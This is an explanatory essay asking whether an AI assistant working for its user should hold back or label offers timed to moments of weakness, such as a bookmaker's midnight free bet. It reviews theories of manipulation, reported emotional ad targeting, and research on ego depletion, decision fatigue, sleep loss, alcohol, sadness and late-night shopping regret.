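# Should AI assistants shield users from persuasion timed to moments of weakness?

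## What does it mean to time persuasion to a moment of weakness?

Timed targeting means timing a persuasive message to reach someone during a likely moment of weakness. A moment of weakness is a passing state, such as exhaustion, craving, distress or having just lost money, in which a person judges an offer less well than usual. Sellers have always had some sense of when people are easier to persuade, but a shopkeeper had to wait for the customer to walk in. A lender or betting company can reach people by phone at any hour, and can sometimes infer their state from the phone's data. AI assistants on the same phones can now read incoming messages and act on them. An assistant that worked for its user, and not for a seller, could label a badly timed offer, hold it until morning or delay the purchase. Whether it should depends partly on how much timing affects people's decisions, and partly on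 who gets to decide what a tired or upset adult sees.

Suppose Dana has lost £200 on a football match. At 00:40 her bookmaker messages her, offering a free bet that expires in 30 minutes. Her AI assistant has access to her notifications, so it could show the offer straight away, delay it, or show it with a comment.

Dana knows how she feels, roughly what she can afford, and any promises she has made to herself about betting, but she doesn't know why the message came at 00:40. Right now she wants her £200 back, though at teatime she might have said she wanted to be asleep by midnight.

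The persuader's system is the software the bookmaker uses to decide whom to message, what to offer and when. It holds her betting record, including tonight's loss, and her responses to earlier promotions. The bookmaker has set it up to produce more betting, but the software can exploit weakness even if no one at the company intends it to. If people click more often just after losing, a system tuned to get more clicks will tend to message them then.

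The assistant can see the message, the time, and perhaps a bank alert and an early meeting in the calendar, but not the reason the bookmaker's system sent the message at that minute. If the assistant is user-aligned, it serves the interests Dana would endorse on reflection, which may differ from what she asks for at 00:40.

The claims in this story are not all equally well established. The case for shielding Dana from the timing of the message depends on the claim that the free bet does more harm at 00:40 than it would have done the next afternoon. This is more specific than the claim that people who have just lost money late at night judge bets worse than usual, or the claim that betting promotions do harm, which could be true of promotions that arrive at noon. A laboratory study of tired people doesn't establish the claim about timing, and neither does a survey linking adverts to gambling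 losses.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, use "persuasion" to mean giving people reasons that they can reflect on and evaluate. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, which covers almost any way of changing someone's mind. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She can persuade them by arguing that summer shoppers come in the evening and bring commissions, or by offering overtime pay. If she threatens to sack anyone who leaves, that is coercion, because it removes every acceptable option but one. The staff still understand what is going on. Manipulation, on this account, is hidden influence, in which the manipulator finds a weak spot in how someone makes decisions and uses it to steer them without their realising.

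Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle holds that manipulating people means pushing their beliefs, desires or emotions away from what those ought to be, which can happen in full view. Moti Gorin's example is an employee who openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that she knows what is happening, so she has been coerced if she cannot resist and moved by bad reasons if she can but doesn't. That reply seems strained, because the employee is relying on her craving, and "bad reasons" is an odd name for that. A broader definition fits the case better: manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's judgement rather than by giving them reasons, whether or not they notice.

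The choice of definition makes a practical difference to Dana. Everybody knows why bookmakers give away free bets, but she can't see why this one came when it did. If manipulation has to be hidden, an assistant could largely solve the problem by telling her "this offer probably came because you have just lost," because she could then weigh that fact along with everything else. On the broader definition, telling her this might help very little, since the urge to win the money back can persist even after a full explanation of who is exploiting it.

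Timing can also turn an acceptable message into a manipulative one. Uber has sent prompts to drivers who try to log off, telling them they are a few dollars short of a round-number target. Susser and colleagues judge these prompts pushy but not manipulative, because they are open and hardly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly tied the targets to when a driver's bills were due, so that the prompts arrived just when he was desperate.

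### Passing states and lasting conditions

The law deals more easily with lasting vulnerabilities, such as a gambling disorder, than with passing ones. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, point out that it usually treats vulnerability as a status that a person either has or lacks. American privacy law, for instance, gives special protection to children under 13. They prefer the view of Florencia Luna, who writes on research ethics, that vulnerability is "a layer and not a label", which situations can add or remove. They give the example of a man who goes through a trauma and starts drinking. He may be open to exploitation night after night without belonging to any group that the law protects. Dana, an unremarkable adult for most of the week, could be in much the same position.

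People also misjudge how strongly their current state affects them, an error the economist George Loewenstein called the hot-cold empathy gap. A person is in a "hot" state when a visceral force such as thirst, fear, pain or craving is active, and in a "cold" state when none is. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot one will change what they want and do. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* cites a finding by Sayette and colleagues that smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a strong craving. Other researchers have found similar gaps for thirst, for embarrassing public performances and among heroin addicts. People in a hot state also tend to overestimate how well they are managing their own behaviour, according to the account of Loewenstein's work in *The Behavioral Factors That Influence Person-Centered Social Care*.

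Both errors hurt Dana by making a betting limit seem unnecessary. On a quiet afternoon she can't quite imagine wanting to chase a loss, and at 00:40 she feels in control.

Not every hot state is a moment of weakness. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* starts from what it calls overwhelming evidence that hunger, arousal and emotion make people more impulsive, but reports that hunger was associated with advantageous decisions. Each state, and tiredness in particular, therefore needs its own evidence of impairment.

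### Where the worry came from

Critics have accused advertisers of exploiting weakness since at least Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). The legal version of this complaint dates from 1999, when Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that firms will use whatever psychologists learn about irrational behaviour, and that competition may drive out the firms that refuse. They called this market manipulation. The stock example is the $9.99 price, which works because buyers read it as closer to $9 than to $10.

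In *Digital Market Manipulation*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2014) argues that someone who acts sensibly most of the time may be vulnerable "for a short window" after a long day, and that a firm with the right data could soon target that window. A $9.99 price tag, by contrast, is the same for everybody at every hour. The paper opens with a marketing study that purported to show that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings, and that advised companies to sell beauty products in these "prime vulnerability moments". Calo then imagines a dieter whose phone delivers a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he is least able to resist. Good salespeople could already read one customer, and mass advertising could already reach millions, but Calo argued that "the systemization of the personal" was new because it does both at once.

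Calo accepts that not every impulse purchase threatens anyone's autonomy, and that firms often use what they know about their customers to please them. He wants regulators to step in only where the firm's interests and the customer's clearly diverge, as when a florist raises the price for a woman because it knows she has just quarrelled with her spouse. However, the doughnut text and the florist are thought experiments, and the picture of a shopper worn down by her hundredth decision of the day relies on research into willpower that has since come into serious doubt. Calo showed what firms would have a motive to do, but not that many were doing it or how well it worked.

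Three years later, on 1 May 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that seemed to describe a real case. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the 23-page document described how algorithms could tell when users as young as 14 felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless", and how advertisers could reach them at moments when they "need a confidence boost". SiliconANGLE (2017) reported that two senior Australian executives had prepared it as part of a pitch to a major bank, and that it covered 6.4 million school pupils, students and young workers. The charity Money and Mental Health explained that a retailer might care because "when we're down, our defences are down too". It said its own research had found that buying things to feel better brings brief relief and then self-blame.

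Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that the story was misleading. "Facebook does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state," it wrote. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to target adverts. It admitted that the research had bypassed its normal review process. Whether Facebook had done what the document described remained an open question, but Susser and colleagues argue that the practice would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", since few teenagers would know why they were seeing that advert at that moment.

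In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, Wynn-Williams (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that emotional targeting was widespread throughout her years as an executive at the company now called Meta. She alleged that the company identified teenagers in a fragile state and sold advertisers access to them. Senator Charles Grassley's letter to Meta the same month (Grassley, 2025) relays her example of a girl who deletes a selfie and then sees adverts for beauty products and weight-loss supplements. It also quotes internal messages about how to answer *The Australian*. When Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm "that we don't target on the basis of insecurity", the deputy privacy chief, Rob Sherman, answered, "That's correct, unfortunately."

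Those messages seriously undermine the 2017 denial. In a later letter, carried by Capitol Releases, senators noted that Meta had not disputed the messages' accuracy. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reports that Grassley was still asking for a full response in July 2026. However, an executive's inability to confirm the denial is not a record of an advertising campaign. Wynn-Williams supports her account with a patent application on inferring personality traits and a 2016 guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions", which are evidence of capability and interest. Neither she nor Grassley gives figures on how reaching teenagers at low moments affected sales or the teenagers themselves.

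### Meeting a need or exploiting a weakness

To tell whether a sale exploits a moment of weakness, it helps to look at the buyer's judgement. The seller's choice of moment can't settle much, because plenty of well-timed selling is good service. Calo's question about diverging interests doesn't settle it either, because every seller would like a higher price and every buyer a lower one. The philosopher Allen Wood describes manipulation as disrupting the ways of choosing that people would endorse if their thinking were "lucid and free of error". That suggests a calm-state test, which asks whether the person would accept the same offer, with the same needs, when calm, and whether they would later endorse having accepted it. If both answers are yes, the seller has met a need, but if either is no, there is reason to suspect that the sale depended on the weakness.

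The words "with the same needs" matter because they exclude offers timed to a change in what people need. A man who sells umbrellas when it rains is making such an offer, since rain gives people a reason to buy one without impairing their judgement. A calm person facing the same wet walk home would also buy one and be glad of it afterwards.

An advert for nicotine gum that appears during a craving is aimed at a moment of weakness, but it is acceptable if the smoker wants to quit. She would choose the gum over a cigarette when calm, and she will be glad the next day that she did. An assistant that blocked every message timed to a craving would therefore block some of the most useful ones. However, what a smoker would choose when calm is not a sufficient test, because smokers who aren't craving underestimate what the craving will be like and may turn down help they are going to need. The test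 should be what a clear-headed person would choose given that the craving is coming.

Suppose a tow-truck driver finds a motorist stranded at 2 a.m. and charges three times the daytime rate. A calm motorist with no other truck for miles would pay it too, so the offer doesn't depend on a weakened state of mind. She may say later that she was right to accept and that the price was outrageous. The offer may still be unfair, but the unfairness comes from her lack of alternatives, which makes it closer to coercion than to manipulation. If an assistant held back the driver's message until she felt better, she would be stranded for longer.

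The test is harder to apply to funerals. A widow needs a funeral and would accept one in any state of mind, but the undertaker's suggestion that her husband deserved the oak coffin, at £2,000 more, is a separate offer. Perhaps she would have chosen the plain coffin with a clear head. But there is no calm version of her with the same needs, because the grief that clouds her judgement also makes the funeral matter. Asking her a year later helps somewhat, but the same pitch will leave some widows feeling used and others glad that they spent the money.

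A lender who offers payday loans on the 28th of the month has picked the day when people run short of money, much as an umbrella seller picks a rainy day. The comparison holds for a borrower whose boiler has broken and who repays the loan on payday. It fails for one who accepts in a panic, can't repay and has to borrow again. Both receive the same message at the same time, so judging the offer requires knowing the borrower's finances and how clearly she was thinking when she accepted.

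Dana's free bet raises a similar problem. The bet itself costs her nothing, and she might well accept it when calm. A fair test considers everything the offer is meant to lead to, including any deposit she makes at one in the morning after the free bet loses. The offer may pass if she enjoys betting, sticks to a budget and would happily bet again the next day, but it fails if she would be appalled at breakfast that she had kept betting.

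Her view at breakfast will also depend on luck. If the free bet had won £300, she might endorse the whole evening. A better test is whether, before she knows any of the results, she would endorse accepting offers of that kind in that state.

The test doesn't work for some people, because it was designed for passing states and needs a usual self to compare with. Someone with a severe gambling disorder may want to bet as much at noon as at midnight, and someone with constant money worries may never be really calm. Even when there is a usual self, the assistant can't consult it at 00:40. It would have to predict what a calm Dana would say, or rely on something she told it earlier. If Loewenstein is right, she was probably underestimating then how much she would want to bet.

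## Do people decide worse when tired, upset or short of sleep?

The most familiar reason to think Dana judges offers badly at 00:40 is that she has spent the day using up her willpower. On this view, self-control runs down with use. Dana would have used some being polite in emails and some choosing dinner, so by midnight she would have little left for turning down a free bet. If that were right, an assistant would need to know almost nothing about her, because it could assume that every adult is in a moment of weakness by late evening and protect them all based on the time.

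Psychologists call this theory ego depletion, and it dates from work that Roy Baumeister and his colleagues published in 1998. Decision fatigue is the related hypothesis that after making many decisions, people make later ones worse or with less effort. Both ideas match how most people feel at the end of a long day, which is probably one reason they spread so far beyond psychology.

### The willpower experiments

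In the standard experiment, half the participants start with a task that takes self-control, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the other half do an easy version. Everyone then does a second task that takes self-control. If using willpower depletes it, the first group should do worse on the second task.

For years, research suggested that they do. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) report in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* that their earlier meta-analysis, which pooled published studies, estimated the effect of mental depletion at d = 0.62. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At 0.62, the average person who had first done a demanding task would do worse than about 73% of the people who had done an easy one. *Understanding Performance Decrements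 in a Letter-Canceling Task* puts the number of separate tests in the meta-analysis at 198. But small studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than small studies that don't, and when another team corrected for this, the estimate fell close to zero.

Hagger then led a replication in which 23 laboratories ran the same experiment on more than 2,100 people. The effect was d = 0.04, which was compatible with no effect. Defenders of the theory objected that the experiment had used an unusual task.

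Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) tried to answer that objection in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*. They asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks that represented the theory well, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. In some laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page, then either continued with the same rule or switched to a more complicated one that depended on the neighbouring vowels. Researchers then timed how long they persisted with tracing puzzles, two of which had no solution. In other laboratories, participants wrote a story, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon.

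Depletion had an effect of d = 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14). With an effect that size, the average depleted person does worse than about 52% of people who are not depleted. The data were 4.4 times as likely if depletion had no effect as if it had the modest effect of around 0.30 that the team had specified in advance.

Some doubt remains. The planned analysis by Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. When they included everyone, the effect rose to 0.08 and became statistically significant. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), which tested 1,775 participants in 12 laboratories, found a small but significant effect (d = 0.10). In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, Englert and Bertrams (2021) argue that the 36-laboratory study is not evidence for or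 against ego depletion.

A better reason for caution is that the experiment barely tired anyone. On a seven-point scale, people given the hard task rated their fatigue at 3.3 on average, compared with 2.9 for the others. The effect also looked larger among participants who reported more fatigue, although that finding was exploratory. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a few minutes of tedious effort barely affect self-control, but much weaker evidence about someone at the end of a fourteen-hour day.

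### Judges before lunch

The best-known evidence on decisions across a whole working day comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks split each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request did seem to take more work, since favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.2.

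The first criticism was that the order of the cases mattered. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole at any hour, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they controlled for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thought the effect was too big. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, about fifty times what Hagger's 23 laboratories had found. He then simulated a judge who never gets tired, but who has a rough time limit for each session and won't start a case that looks likely to overrun it. Favourable rulings take longer, so the judge tends to leave them until after the break. In the simulation, with five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would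 still fit but only 12% of the favourable ones. The last slots therefore fill with quick refusals, and the graph looks much like the real one.

This explanation works only if judges can roughly tell how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that judges saw no details in advance. Glöckner replies that a rough cue, such as the thickness of the file, would be enough. He also found that a smaller artefact could appear even if judges couldn't foresee a case's length, partly because the original analysis dropped the last 5% of cases in each session.

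Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole boards using new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings without excluding the late cases. The share of successful requests fell from about 60% to about 30%, a much smaller drop than before but still a large one. They checked whether lawyers or the judges' time management could explain the drop, and concluded that neither was the main cause.

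Meier and colleagues also have evidence on whether the later decisions were worse, which this literature usually lacks. A tired judge might decide differently without deciding worse, for example by being more cautious. They estimate that each extra percentage point in a prisoner's chance of parole cut his chance of returning to prison by 0.6 points. If so, the refusals that came from a bad slot in the queue were mostly mistakes. This assumes that the slot affected prisoners only through the ruling, which the critics dispute. Even if the assumption holds, nobody knows whether the judges were tired, hungry, bored or in a bad mood.

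### Nurses on overlapping shifts

As parole hearings illustrate, tired people at work are hard to study because the cases change during the day along with the person deciding them. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by studying Sweden's national medical advice line. Specialist nurses on the line rate how urgently callers need to see someone, from 0 ("wait") to 4 ("immediately"). Calls go to whichever nurse is free, so nurses can't pick their patients.

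The morning and afternoon shifts overlap between 13:00 and 17:00. The morning nurses in the comparison had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same pool of patients at the same time of day, and the same nurses worked both shifts on different days, so the comparison comes close to an experiment that assigns tiredness at random. The study also compared intense runs of calls just before and just after a break of 8 to 40 minutes.

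Andersson and colleagues developed their methods on 203,100 earlier calls. They then wrote down their hypotheses, exclusions and tests, and a journal accepted the plan before they had access to the new data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Setting the tests in advance matters because it is easy to find decision fatigue by looking for it after seeing the data. Researchers have attributed both surgeons recommending fewer operations and doctors prescribing more antibiotics to fatigue.

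The researchers reasoned that thinking takes more effort when people are tired, so tired people gather less information and rely more on what they already expect. They therefore predicted that tired nurses would more often give their default rating, meaning the one each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a patient to be seen is safe and saves asking further questions.

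| Comparison | Choosing the personal default (odds ratio; 1 = no difference) | Urgency rating (Cohen's d; 0 = no difference) |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) |
| Before a break against after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The brackets show 95% credible intervals, the ranges in which the true values probably lie. All four effects are small, and the two in the second row are in the opposite direction to the one expected.

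Andersson and colleagues based their verdict on Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

Bayes factor = P(data, if there is no effect) ÷ P(data, if there is an effect)

In all four tests, the results were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness made no difference as if it had the predicted effect. How likely decision fatigue is to be false also depends on what you believed beforehand. Someone who started at even odds should end at 22 to 1 against it, while someone who had thought it ten times more likely to be true than false should end at only about 2 to 1 against.

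To calculate how probable the data would be if there were an effect, researchers also have to say how large an effect they would expect. Andersson and colleagues assumed effects with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale that only runs from 0 to 4. Allowing for impossibly large effects makes the data look less probable under that hypothesis when the real effect is tiny. In a rough recalculation from their published estimate for urgency in the shift overlap, using a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10 changes the factor from 22 against an effect to about 3 in favour of one. The comparisons around breaks would still count against decision fatigue, but by factors of about 4 and 6.

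The intervals are therefore a better guide than the Bayes factors. The study was designed to detect an effect of d = 0.20, half the size of one that some of the same researchers had earlier reported among orthopaedic surgeons. Both urgency intervals comfortably exclude an effect of 0.20, but the one for the shift overlap is compatible with an effect of about 0.05, so decision fatigue could exist among these nurses and be too small to matter.

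The same data also show how the larger effects in other studies might arise. Nurses gave the top urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00, 19.3% at around 18:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at midnight, when ordinary clinics have closed, and the rise almost disappeared when nurses at different stages of a shift were taking calls from the same pool. Without that comparison, the rise could be mistaken for fatigue building up over the day.

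### Counting studies

The evidence for decision fatigue looks stronger in the wider literature. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, gathered 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative, and found significant evidence of decision fatigue in 45% of the cases that tested for it. If the effect didn't exist and every test were sound, only about 5% would be significant by chance. The 45% can therefore be read as strong support, but it also means that most of the cases found no significant evidence.

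Counting the studies that found decision fatigue gives a biased study the same weight as a good one. If most studies use the time of day as a stand-in for tiredness, and the patients also change over the day, many will find "fatigue" whether or not anyone is tired. Small studies err in the other direction, by missing real effects. The count also doesn't measure how large the effects were. Maier and colleagues found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently, so the tests weren't all measuring the same thing.

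An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024), looked at 262,456 consultations in Australia and found results that are hard to interpret. For every 15 patients a doctor had already seen that day, the odds of prescribing antibiotics rose by 8.7%, and the odds of prescribing statins, which are preventive heart drugs, fell by 21.9%. Both changes fitted the prediction that doctors would drift towards whatever was easier. But opioid prescriptions didn't change, and prescriptions for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, fell, contrary to the prediction. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, among other things, but they used the patient's place in the queue to measure fatigue. People who want an appointment at the end of the day may well have more sore throats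 and fewer cholesterol checks, which could also explain the changes in antibiotic and statin prescriptions.

Of these studies, the Swedish one has the cleanest comparison and found the least evidence of decision fatigue. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, still treat the effect as established and take the Swedish result as a sign that it depends on the setting, which may be so.

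### Going without sleep

The evidence that lack of sleep worsens decisions is stronger than the evidence that making many decisions in a row does. In *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a review of 25 articles, 16 linked lost sleep to worse decisions. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites another review in which 25 of 32 studies linked it to riskier decisions. These counts have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, but many of the studies behind them are experiments, in which researchers keep people awake and then compare them with rested people or with the same people when rested. The mix of patients can't explain the results of such experiments.

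Much of this work uses gambling games. In the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from several decks, some of which offer large immediate gains but lose money overall. Healthy players are expected to give up those gains for the decks that pay better in the long run (Singh, 2013, *Dual conception of risk in the Iowa Gambling Task*). Sleep-deprived players choose more from the risky decks, according to *Risk-Based Decision Making*.

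In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and had them bet on dice. The students took more risks the longer they stayed awake, and the changes often appeared 15 or 20 hours in. They could still learn from wins, but they got worse at learning from losses. Both changes would be bad for someone who is awake late and has just lost £200. If Dana got up at seven, she has been awake for nearly 18 hours when the bookmaker's message arrives.

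Brain imaging also links lost sleep to changes in how people decide. In *Sleep Deprivation Biases the Neural Mechanisms Underlying Economic Preferences* (2011), Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues scanned volunteers who were choosing between gambles after a normal night and after a night without sleep. After the sleepless night, the volunteers shifted from guarding against losses to seeking bigger gains. As they chose, a brain region involved in valuing rewards became more active, and one that responds to losses became less active. The scans suggest a mechanism for this shift, but the evidence that sleep loss impairs decisions still comes from the choices themselves.

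The findings differ for milder sleep loss, which is the kind most people have. Sundelin, Bayard and colleagues (2019), in *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback*, tested the same 25 people after two nights with four hours in bed and after two nights with eight. The short nights didn't change how much they gambled or how far the wording of a choice swayed them. Sundelin and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments told players the result after each bet, so sleepy players might have done badly because they learned poorly, not because they had become more willing to take risks. This fits what Xu and colleagues found about losses. However, at least one study in the 25-article review unexpectedly found riskier choices after several short nights but no change after one night with no sleep at all.

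With samples of 25 or 37, some of this disagreement is probably noise. No test in this field has matched the scale of the 36-laboratory test of ego depletion, an effect that also looked very solid before it was tested on that scale. It seems fairly safe to say that a night without sleep makes people worse at gambling games in which they have to learn from their losses, but it is less clear whether one late evening does.

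### Drink, craving and low mood

The most direct evidence on betting comes from studies of alcohol. Kyngdon and Dickerson (1999), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Prior Alcohol Consumption on a Simulated Gambling Activity*, gave 40 participants either three alcoholic drinks or three placebos, and then a cash stake to gamble with. The drinkers played about twice as many rounds, and half of them lost the whole stake, compared with 15% of the placebo group. Cronce and Corbin (2010) ran a larger experiment with 130 people and a simulated slot machine. Their drinkers made bigger bets and ran out of money sooner, but didn't persist longer. Alcohol doesn't worsen every kind of choice. When Ortner, MacDonald and Olmstead (2003) offered people a smaller sum now or a larger one later, the drinkers were more patient.

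Craving is harder to interpret, because wanting something more isn't in itself a mistake. A thirsty person is right to pay more for water. It is more telling if a craving for one thing distorts choices about another, as Giordano and colleagues (2002) found in 13 patients being treated for opioid dependence. They tested the patients both soon after a dose of medication and when the next dose was due. In mild withdrawal, the patients gave less weight to delayed heroin, as expected, but they also gave less weight to delayed money. The sample was tiny, and opioid withdrawal is very different from an urge to place another bet.

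The psychologist Jennifer Lerner has done the main work on sadness. In *The Financial Costs of Sadness* (2013), Lerner, Li and Weber showed people a sad, disgusting or neutral film clip, then offered them a choice between money now and more money later. Across three experiments, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the typical neutral one to avoid a three-month wait. Disgust didn't have this effect, so unpleasant feelings in general can't be the explanation. Lerner's group later reported, with much larger samples, that sadness also increased smokers' craving for cigarettes. An independent replication on the scale of the ego-depletion projects would make these findings much more secure.

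Meier and colleagues cite work from outside the laboratory in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team had lost. They also cite a finding that American judges are harsher just after the clocks go forward and people lose an hour's sleep, although the legal scholar Holger Spamann has disputed this finding.

### From the laboratory to the phone

The Swedish nurses differ from Dana in important ways. They are trained, they follow a decision-support system, and none of their options tempts them the way getting her £200 back tempts Dana. The overlap comparison also covers the afternoon, not the middle of the night, and the tired nurses had been at work for six and a half hours on average. The null result is good evidence that hours of demanding decisions needn't noticeably change how professionals make the next one, but it doesn't show that people who are sleepless, drunk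 or miserable choose as well as they usually do.

Even if decision fatigue were real, it might not help sellers much. According to the theory, tired people tend to choose whatever takes least effort, which for the parole judges meant refusing. Choudhury and Saravanan cite a study in which mentally fatigued people preferred low-risk, low-return options to riskier ones that paid more. A shopper in that state might put the phone down and go to bed. But which option takes least effort depends on how the offer is designed, and a free bet that takes one tap and expires in half an hour is very easy to accept.

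An assistant that treated every evening as a moment of weakness would be relying on the weakest evidence in this section. How long Dana has been awake is a better clue than how many decisions she has made, and whether she has been drinking is probably better still. But none of these experiments varied when a real seller's offer arrived. The sadness studies come closest, because people in different moods received the same offer, but researchers chose both the mood and the moment, and the stakes were modest sums of the researchers' money.

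## Do people regret what they buy late at night?

Unlike the laboratory studies, online shops' records show what people bought with their own money, at what minute, and whether they sent it back. Gong, Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Sleep deprivation and post-purchase regret*, analysed 1,625,472 orders from a large Chinese retailer in June and July 2021. According to a preprint of the same study, *Sleep Deprivation and Shopping Regret* (2022), customers returning an item had to pick a reason from a list, and they counted an order as regretted if the customer picked "no longer want it" within ten days.

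By that measure, customers regretted 7.0% of all orders. About half of these returns came on the first day. On that day, customers returned 5.29% of orders placed between midnight and 6 a.m., compared with 3.40% of other orders. After that, the two rates converged.

Night orders were also more expensive, averaging ¥340 against ¥270, and more of them came from long-standing customers. Gong and colleagues adjusted for price, discounts, sale periods, the day of the week, and the customer's sex and history with the site. That left a gap of 1.36 percentage points over the full ten days (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.50). With this many orders, chance can't explain the gap, but the cause may be something other than tiredness.

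### Tired shoppers or a midnight sale

The study has no data on anyone's sleep. It counts everyone who orders between midnight and 6 a.m. as sleep-deprived, including a night-shift worker who slept until four in the afternoon. It also counts someone shopping at 10 p.m. after two terrible nights as rested. Errors like these would normally make a real effect of tiredness look smaller than it is. The bigger problem is that other things besides tiredness change at midnight.

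Chinese retailers often open big sales at midnight, including the one on 18 June, which falls in the middle of the data. Sale periods account for 40.9% of the night orders but 27.1% of the others. Someone who orders at 00:05 to get a sale price, then changes their mind the next morning, might have been wide awake and acting sensibly. When Gong and colleagues removed 18 June, the gap fell to 1.09 points. When they also removed the five days on either side, it fell to 0.82, so about 40% of the original gap depended on those eleven days.

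Even 0.82 may be too high. About 462,000 orders came from sale periods, and the widest exclusion removed only 259,000, so at least 200,000 sale orders were still in the data. Tuesdays also account for 22.8% of night orders but only 14.1% of the rest, and it's hard to see why tiredness would cause that difference. If a sale opened at midnight on Tuesday 1 June, the first day of the data, it would explain the pattern, and the exclusions would not have removed it.

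The hourly figures, which include the sales, give more reason for doubt. They compare each hour with 8 to 9 p.m., after the same adjustments.

| Hour of the order | Extra returns per 100 orders (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 11 p.m. | 0.67 (0.40 to 0.93) |
| Midnight | 2.24 (1.95 to 2.53) |
| 1 a.m. | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.44) |
| 2 a.m. | 0.82 (0.31 to 1.34) |
| 3 a.m. | 1.00 (0.33 to 1.68) |
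| 4 a.m. | 1.11 (0.36 to 1.86) |
| 5 a.m. | 0.81 (0.22 to 1.41) |
| 9 a.m. | 0.61 (0.35 to 0.86) |
| Noon | 0.58 (0.33 to 0.84) |
| 3 p.m. | 0.18 (−0.07 to 0.43) |

Regret peaks in the hour after midnight and then halves. If lack of sleep were the main cause, regret should rise through the night, or at least stay high. A midnight sale would produce this pattern, although the people shopping at 4 a.m. may also be different people, including early risers who have had a full night's sleep.

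The daytime figures don't fit the theory either. Gong and colleagues based their prediction on ego depletion, which implies that people should regret morning orders least and evening orders more. But shoppers returned slightly more of what they bought at 9 a.m. than of what they bought at 8 p.m., and the estimate for 9 a.m. isn't far below the one for 5 a.m.

Gong and colleagues expected tiredness to matter more for beauty products, which people often buy on impulse, than for refrigerators, which people rarely buy that way. The night gap was 3.06 points for beauty products and 1.22 for refrigerators, and only the first was statistically significant. But there were just 7,282 refrigerator orders, so the confidence interval for refrigerators is wide, running from −1.15 to 3.58, and includes the beauty estimate. The difference between the two gaps is 1.84 points with a standard error of about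 1.3, which could easily be chance. The refrigerator gap is also close to the gap for all products, so it is poor evidence that tiredness doesn't affect careful purchases.

They also expected a bigger effect on weekdays, when people who stay up late have to get up for work, and they report gaps of 1.76 points on weekdays and 1.23 at weekends. But these two results may be swapped. The weekday sample is more than twice as large, so its estimate should be more precise, yet its published standard error is larger (0.14 points against 0.09). Swapping the results back would make both standard errors about the size one would expect. It would also mean the gap was bigger at weekends, which counts against the theory.

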